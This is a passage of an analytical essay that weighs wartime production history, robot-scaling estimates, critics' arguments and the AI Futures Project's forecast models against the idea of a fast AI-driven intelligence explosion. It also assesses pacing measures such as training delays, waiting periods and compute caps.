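The history of Willow Run strengthens the doubt. Cutting 37 months to 12 would mean removing two-thirds of the delay. A superintelligence could have redrawn the B-24 in an afternoon, planned the assembly line without mistakes and coached every new riveter, but it could have done much less about the shortages of machine tools and housing. Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from bad drawings, poor planning and inexperience. If they caused half of it and AI had eliminated that half, the plant would still have taken a year and a half.

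The comparison is also unfair to *AI 2027* because Ford started with an empty field, whereas the scenario starts with existing car factories. But existing factories help less than they seem to. When Ford prepared to make aircraft engines at its huge car plant in Dearborn, it had only about a tenth of the tools it needed.

### Special economic zones

*AI 2027* predicts that governments will set aside special economic zones where AI systems can build without the usual regulations. Alexander considers this natural when there are a few superintelligent systems but the economy is otherwise unchanged. The systems could cover an unwanted desert with factories. Since they would start in existing car factories, he suggests that early zones might cover just a few blocks of Detroit.

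A zone would remove permits, planning disputes, some safety rules and the local opposition that data centres face. But Willow Run had government backing and still fell behind schedule, mostly because it lacked people and workable designs. A desert zone would also begin without power lines, water or suppliers, and its first machines would come from ordinary factories outside it. Zones look most useful later, once robots make most of what the next factory needs.

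### How fast could robots multiply?

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) estimates that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. The number is reasonable by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and a car weighs roughly 20 times as much as a humanoid robot, so the same tonnage would make about 1.8 billion robots. But comparing by weight understates the difficulty, because much of a car is pressed steel, while a robot consists largely of motors, gears, sensors and batteries, and suppliers would have to expand their output of those parts enormously.

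Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) goes beyond the first conversion and describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the number of factories and robots could double about once a year with current physical technology. In the last stage, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

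The tenfold gain in the first stage would mostly need better management, and poor management held back wartime aircraft production. The second stage resembles the growth of that industry, which increased its annual output of military aircraft 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Robots doubling at that pace would take ten years to go from a million to a billion, so Todd's faster figure depends on having a car industry to convert.

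But the aircraft industry grew by taking workers, aluminium and machine tools from the rest of the economy. American manufacturing as a whole only tripled between 1938 and 1943, or about 25% a year, and it started with idle factories and millions of unemployed people. An industrial loop can't grow this way for long, because it soon becomes most of the economy and has to expand the mines, smelters and power stations as well. Forethought answers that robots would supply the labour for all of these, an option no wartime government had. That difference is real, but it makes the war a poor guide to how fast the whole loop could grow.

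The analogy is also weak for chip factories. A car plant can be converted to make bombers or robots, but not advanced chips, which need extremely clean buildings and machines that few companies can make. A superintelligence that could buy every carmaker in America would still have to wait for chips to put in its robots. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024, despite large subsidies and a manufacturing process it already used in Taiwan. This took a year and a half longer than Willow Run took to reach a rate of one bomber an hour.

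### What the famous cases leave out

People remember these four cases because they succeeded. Truman made the same complaint about a new Curtiss-Wright aircraft plant as he did about Willow Run, but nobody now cites that plant as a model. The Pentagon's Replicator programme fell far short of its target despite a firm deadline. During the Iraq war, soldiers urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Even within Warp Speed, only three of the six vaccines the government backed had won American authorisation by the spring of 2021. A fair estimate of how much urgency speeds up production would include the failures, but nobody seems to have made one.

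All four successes also started from something that already existed. Ford had another company's bomber, SpektreWorks had the Shahed, Ukrainian workshops had hobby drones and Chinese parts, and Moderna had years of research. Almost every aircraft the United States built in large numbers during the war was in development before June 1940. Emergencies seem to speed up the production of working designs much more than the development of new ones. Humanoid robots already exist, which helps Todd's case, but nobody has built a factory that can copy itself.

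Steckler concludes that most, but not all, barriers to military AI would fall if the United States entered a total war with an equal adversary. Political obstacles would fall early. After Pearl Harbor, Washington took only weeks to create a War Production Board with sweeping power over industry. Bureaucracy would speed up as the political obstacles fell, and military culture would change once clinging to old methods started getting people killed.

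Testing would get shorter but wouldn't disappear, because commanders won't use equipment that endangers their own troops. When the government rushed the B-29 into production before testing was complete, it lost more of the bombers to engine problems than to the enemy. No amount of money would solve some technical problems. The United States would also still lack batteries, rare earths and simple chips that it can't make in quantity, and units would need time to learn how to fight with the new equipment. Steckler adds that the country had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War and might not have that long next time.

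This is one expert's judgement, but the four cases support it. It suggests that institutional delay is a weak reason to expect a slow industrial loop, because governments that feel threatened can remove much of that delay in weeks. Missing parts and factories are a stronger reason. Superintelligent engineers might solve the technical problems that defeat a wartime crash programme, but they would still need people or robots to build factories such as battery plants.

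## Whether critics have modelled the constraints

Critics of the intelligence explosion often list obstacles, such as the time it takes to build a factory, test a vaccine or train a pilot even in an emergency, and conclude that AI progress will be gradual. To check that conclusion, a reader needs to know which feedback loop each obstacle affects, how large its effect is, whether it eases as AI improves or companies spend more, and whether it delays progress once, lowers its rate or caps it.

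People who predict an explosion need to answer the same questions, because leaving a constraint out of a forecast means assuming it has no effect.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss local opposition to data centres, for example, but leave it out of their equations. They cite a report in The Economist that developers have cancelled $85 billion of American projects in three years. That is about 12% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has so far caused modest delays. It affects the economic loop through the supply of chips, and spending more helps only a little because developers still need a county that will accept the project.

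### Naam's calculation

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives a much more definite number than most sceptics. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the software loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calibration put the loop less than a factor of two below the threshold.

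Depending on which published estimates are used, the model's feedback loop is either too weak or just strong enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. METR's survey of technical workers suggests that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes research about 3% more productive. With that figure and the return to research estimated for chess, the loop is six times too weak. With the 9% per point implied by Anthropic's engineers and the higher return estimated for language models, it is slightly stronger than it needs to be. In a note from METR (2026), two of the people who built the model called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

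Naam also calls his figure tentative, and it describes the loop as it is now. If the gain in research productivity per ECI point doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would disappear in a little over two years and a tenfold one in a little over three. If the gain stayed constant, the shortfall would never disappear. A forecast of slow progress therefore needs estimates of both the loop's present strength and how fast it is strengthening.

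Naam argues, in part, that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. He published this argument in September, before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and before Claude Fable 5.2 beat the earlier ECI trend. These findings remove one of his supporting arguments, but they don't refute his calculation, because progress can speed up without sustaining itself.

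Naam's evidence from OpenAI is stronger. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, doubling the tokens increases the number of experiments by about 7%. If progress comes from experiments, AI labour has had a very weak effect on it.

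But experiments also need chips, so if OpenAI's supply of chips per researcher grew slowly, the number of experiments could not have grown much, no matter how useful the agents were. The count also doesn't measure quality. An agent that uses a million tokens to choose a better experiment is useful but doesn't raise the total. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that experimental compute is scarce than that AI is a poor researcher.

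Naam also finds that running more agents in parallel helps to solve more problems quickly but helps much less with harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. The models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains. This objection is directly relevant because it concerns λ, the exponent in the Jones equation that describes how well researchers work in parallel. A possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the hardest in mathematics, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. But one success doesn't show how much of the work a swarm a tenth as large could have done.

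### Losses that grow with scale

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is now central to building better AI, but argues that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He says agents are good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. He also says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks.

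This friction acts on the software loop, but the argument includes no estimate of its strength. Its effect depends heavily on whether the share of research effort lost to it grows. If a constant half of all AI research effort is wasted, progress is slower, but each improvement still raises research effort by the same percentage. The waste then delays an explosion but doesn't prevent one, because a loop that was above its threshold stays above it.

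If waste increases with the number of agents, progress can fade instead of accelerating. Suppose ten times as many agents do only five times as much useful work, and this loss is in addition to the duplication already counted in r. A 1% increase in agents then adds about 0.7% to research effort. With r at 1.3, the strength of the loop falls from 1.3 to 0.91, which is below 1, so progress fades. To break even, ten times as many agents would have to do a little under six times as much useful work.

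Lambert expects losses to grow, writing that more compute and more agents bring "more loss and repetition". Growing losses are the right kind of friction to support his conclusion, but the conclusion also depends on how large they are. A company could measure this by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

"Linear" is also ambiguous, because the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. The best ECI score rose in a nearly straight line for two years, while the algorithms behind it became about three times as efficient every year. Anyone testing Lambert's prediction would first have to choose a scale.

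### The work between the tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to a different step in the argument. In September, Anthropic published a chart showing AI taking over more of the company's research tasks. In a note on it, Narayanan argues that automating tasks is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. AI may do every task that someone can specify and still leave people with the essential work in between, which is hard to describe.

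Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Researchers who use the same few models may also develop increasingly similar ideas, which could slow science down even as each scientist publishes more.

By Amdahl's law, this leftover work would limit research to twice its old speed only if it made up half of the original work. Narayanan's argument suggests that some of this work will probably remain, but the outcome would be slow only if its share were large and didn't shrink.

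The similarity of ideas is more likely to cause a lasting slowdown, because it may increase as AI does more of the research. No one has estimated the size of this effect, and Narayanan thinks it is probably too early to tell whether it will affect AI companies.

Narayanan also considers the human bottleneck desirable because it lets people keep control of AI, and suggests regulating fully autonomous self-improvement. But if people remain in the process partly because companies want them there, a company can remove them when a competitor gets ahead. The bottleneck would then last only as long as companies stay cautious or the law requires it.

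*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that powerful technologies take decades to spread because people and organisations change slowly. This argument is mainly about the use of AI, and so about the economic loop. The essay doesn't estimate how much of the funding for AI research depends on customers who are slow to adopt AI, which is needed to show that slow adoption would slow research.

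### Frictions after superintelligence

Alberto Romero's *Even God can't skip the bureaucrats*, a reply to *AI 2027* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), focuses on what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. Romero argues that an AI able to do everything better than people would not automatically be doing everything, and he lists eight kinds of friction: political, geopolitical, social, cultural, psychological, logistical, economic and bureaucratic.

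The list covers all three loops. A government that shuts down a laboratory stops that laboratory's software loop. The economic loop weakens if investors lose patience because GDP hasn't risen. A shortage of robots slows the industrial loop. Paperwork and workers' habits delay the use of AI, but they affect research only if they reduce its funding.

Romero gives no durations, so the argument fits a revolution that takes three years as well as one that takes 30. It is also largely compatible with the part of *AI 2027* in which superintelligence develops inside data centres while the rest of the world stays the same. *AI 2027* discusses the later frictions through its special economic zones and comparison to Willow Run. However, its one-year figure for converting industry rests on that comparison, and neither side has modelled this stage.

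Some of these frictions could also get stronger as AI improves, because officials may act quickly against a system that frightens them even if they ignored weaker ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Trump administration had a hands-off approach to AI but reacted to Claude Mythos with new policies.

### The numbers behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* puts numbers on its claims, which makes them easier to check. A central number is the research-speed multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it. This single number has to account for everything that happens inside a laboratory, including the wait for chips.

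A tenfold multiplier therefore contains a hidden assumption about how well thinking can replace experiments. In the standard formula with equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, the amount of thinking it requires depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Thinking needed for tenfold research speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times as much |
| 0.8 | About 4,100 times as much |
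| 0.7 | No amount is enough |

Anyone who accepts the multiplier has in effect ruled out the last row. The forecasters may be right to rule it out, but readers can't see that choice from the single number.

The original forecast of when AI would replace human programmers extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. Critics pointed out a more basic problem with this version, which is that infinitely many such doublings take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value.

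If AI starts with tasks that take people 15 minutes, the forecast curve reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) after 28 months. If AI starts with tasks that take 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the curve gets there after 45 months. The forecast therefore barely depends on how capable AI is today, and most of its result comes from the shape of the curve.

The forecasters had given little evidence for that shape, and they had treated the 10% as certain. They had argued for the shape by noting that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but this counted against it, because earlier releases make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies. They agreed to remove the argument, and a later version allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. They had accounted for politics and the wider economy only by adjusting the final forecast by judgement.

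These objections weaken the case for a particular date. They don't identify anything that would slow AI research, so they aren't evidence that progress will be gradual.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced that model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from the time horizon has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon, if any, would let a company do without its programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and offer AI companies' revenue as another guide.

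This method uses revenue to judge how close AI is to automating coding, which is different from modelling revenue as the money that buys the next chips. If customers were slow to adopt a very capable AI, low revenue could make it look less capable than it is.

The group's forecasts changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

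They reach this conclusion by several routes:

| Method | Predicted date for full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
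| Extending programmers' own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of the company. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the METR report, which came out shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR's broader comparison, which included other developers' models, found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup in proportional terms, AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

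The earliest date in the table deserves the least weight. When a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and the outcome seems to happen, the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, made the predicted dates later. Lifland and colleagues say they have not established why their model was wrong.

Still, the forecasters revised their method and reported that progress had been faster than they expected. Others made similar errors. In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. Those forecasts could still prove right, but a doubling at one company by late 2026 makes them look low.

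The dispute with Narayanan is now fairly narrow. Both sides use Anthropic's figures for automation levels, but Lifland and colleagues extend the trend until AI does all the research, while Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does every specified task. Measuring how much faster whole projects finish as the share of automated tasks rises would help to decide between them.

### A six-week delay that costs two to three days

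On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The delay loses so little time because Anthropic's staff and agents keep improving algorithms during the six weeks, so the training run starts with better methods. The company loses only the new model's help during those weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back about two and a half days.

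A rough calculation supports a delay of days instead of weeks, and it fits Lifland's own view that the 6% estimate is a little too low. If the new model scores five ECI points higher than the old one, which was Fable 5.2's margin over the previous record, and each point makes researchers 3–9% more productive, they would get 16–54% more done. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb for converting labour into research speed, research would go 8–27% faster. Six weeks without the model would then delay research by three to nine days.

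The answer would change if research depended more on large training runs, because some algorithms work only at full scale and nobody can test those while the run is on hold. But the chips reserved for the run might be free for smaller experiments, in which case the hold would slow research even less.

Whatever the exact length of the delay, the estimate covers all four questions, which makes it more specific than most arguments about institutional friction. The delay acts on the software loop, lasts a few days, happens once and barely changes the later rate of progress.

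### Waiting periods and compute caps

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for research on the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Even the 14-day wait, a third as long as the training delay, has a much larger effect if it applies to every new model:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | More advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Not given separately | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) |
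| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks (nearly all white-collar work) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months (nearly all white-collar work) |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The similar results don't independently confirm each other, because they come from the same model.

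A waiting period has a larger effect as progress speeds up. If AI's ability doubles every 240 days, a model that is 60 days old is 16% behind the newest one. If ability doubles every 60 days, it is 50% behind. This makes a waiting period unusual among the constraints, most of which ease as AI improves. Lifland's estimates assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If companies could exempt minor updates, the wait would have less effect.

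A related point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is that capabilities can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time (the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once) rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes a month, and successive generations improve software two-, four- and eightfold, and so on. Growth is faster than exponential, with a 64-fold gain after three months, but capabilities are finite on every date. So a minimum generation time rules out a mathematical singularity but allows an explosion in the ordinary sense.

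A cap on compute would do more than a training delay because it would reduce the number of experiments and AI researchers running each day, which a delay does not. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example now uses 64% of its compute for this research. The estimate also shows that the AI Futures Project takes the scarcity of research compute seriously, though it doesn't expect compute to be scarce enough to stop an explosion unless someone restricts it further.

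### Do takeoff models include adoption and procurement?

Many models of a software explosion omit customers by design. In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson examine what happens once AI does all the research, and note that a software explosion would not have to wait for physical manufacturing. Their analysis therefore applies to a feedback loop that runs on installed chips, but it can't show what happens if the loop needs more chips.

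Several broader models include something like adoption. Davidson and colleagues let AI take over a share of the tasks in other sectors. Jones and Tonetti project how quickly machines take over tasks across the economy, and in their model essential tasks that act as "weak links" can hold back national output. Cunningham and colleagues model how revenue responds to better AI, but leave the economic loops out of their calibration. None of them models the time a company takes to reorganise around AI that can already do the work. For example, an insurer might need three years to reorganise before using AI that could automate its claims today.

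Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, combines a model of how compute produces AI with a model of investment and growth in the whole economy. It includes adjustment costs, which make it disproportionately expensive to expand investment quickly and can represent crowded construction sites and overloaded suppliers. These costs slow the building of data centres, which is a separate constraint from slow adoption by customers.

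Adding an adoption delay isn't difficult. Suppose an AI company spends all its revenue on chips, revenue is proportional to the chips it has, and the stock would grow 2.5-fold a year if customers responded immediately. If they respond after a delay, the long-run growth rate *g* satisfies

g = k × e^(−g × delay),

where *k* is the continuous growth rate without a delay, here 0.92 a year. With a one-year delay, the stock of chips grows 1.7-fold a year. With a three-year delay, it grows 1.4-fold. A delay that repeats every time money goes around the loop therefore lowers the rate of growth, even though customers eventually respond in full.

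Outside investors can remove this constraint by providing money before customers do, as they have so far. A realistic model would need to include investors' expectations, which are harder to estimate than the delay before customers pay.

None of these models has a variable for military procurement. That omission is reasonable for the software loop but could matter for the industrial loop. Suppose the stock of robots would double every 12 months if buyers paid for new factories at once. If military orders pay for a fifth of the factories and arrive three years late, the same method gives a doubling time of a little over 14 months. If military orders pay for all of the factories, the doubling time is 29 months. Critics who cite slow procurement therefore need to say what share of the factories would depend on it.

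The table shows how the main arguments and models answer the four questions.

| Work and constraint | Loop | Size of effect | Change over time | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam: weak feedback | Software | 5–10 times below the threshold | No forecast | Lower rate |
| Lambert: wasted effort | Software | Described in words | Worse with more agents | Lower rate |
| Narayanan: work between tasks | Software | Described in words | Lasts while people keep the work | Limit on speed |
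| The Algorithmic Bridge: eight frictions | Mainly economic and industrial | Described in words | Some fade, others appear | Delay |
| Cunningham and colleagues: weak feedback | Software; economic loops not calibrated | 9% gain per ECI point, 15% needed | Easing | Lower rate |
| Davidson and colleagues: tasks AI can't do | Software and economic | Singularity within six years if AI does 5% of tasks in other sectors | Eases as AI takes over tasks | Delay |
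| Jones and Tonetti: weak links | National output | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 or nearly 10% by 2040 | Eases with automation | Lower rate, lasting if people keep essential tasks |
| GATE: adjustment costs | Economic | Varies with the inputs | Depends on the pace of investment | Lower rate |
| Lifland: six-week training delay | Software | 2–3 days | Happens once | Delay |
| Gould and Bostock: 60-day wait for every model | Software | 126 days | Costs more as progress speeds up | Lower rate |
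| Larsen and Dean: 15% compute cap | Software | About a year | Lasts as long as the cap | Lower rate |
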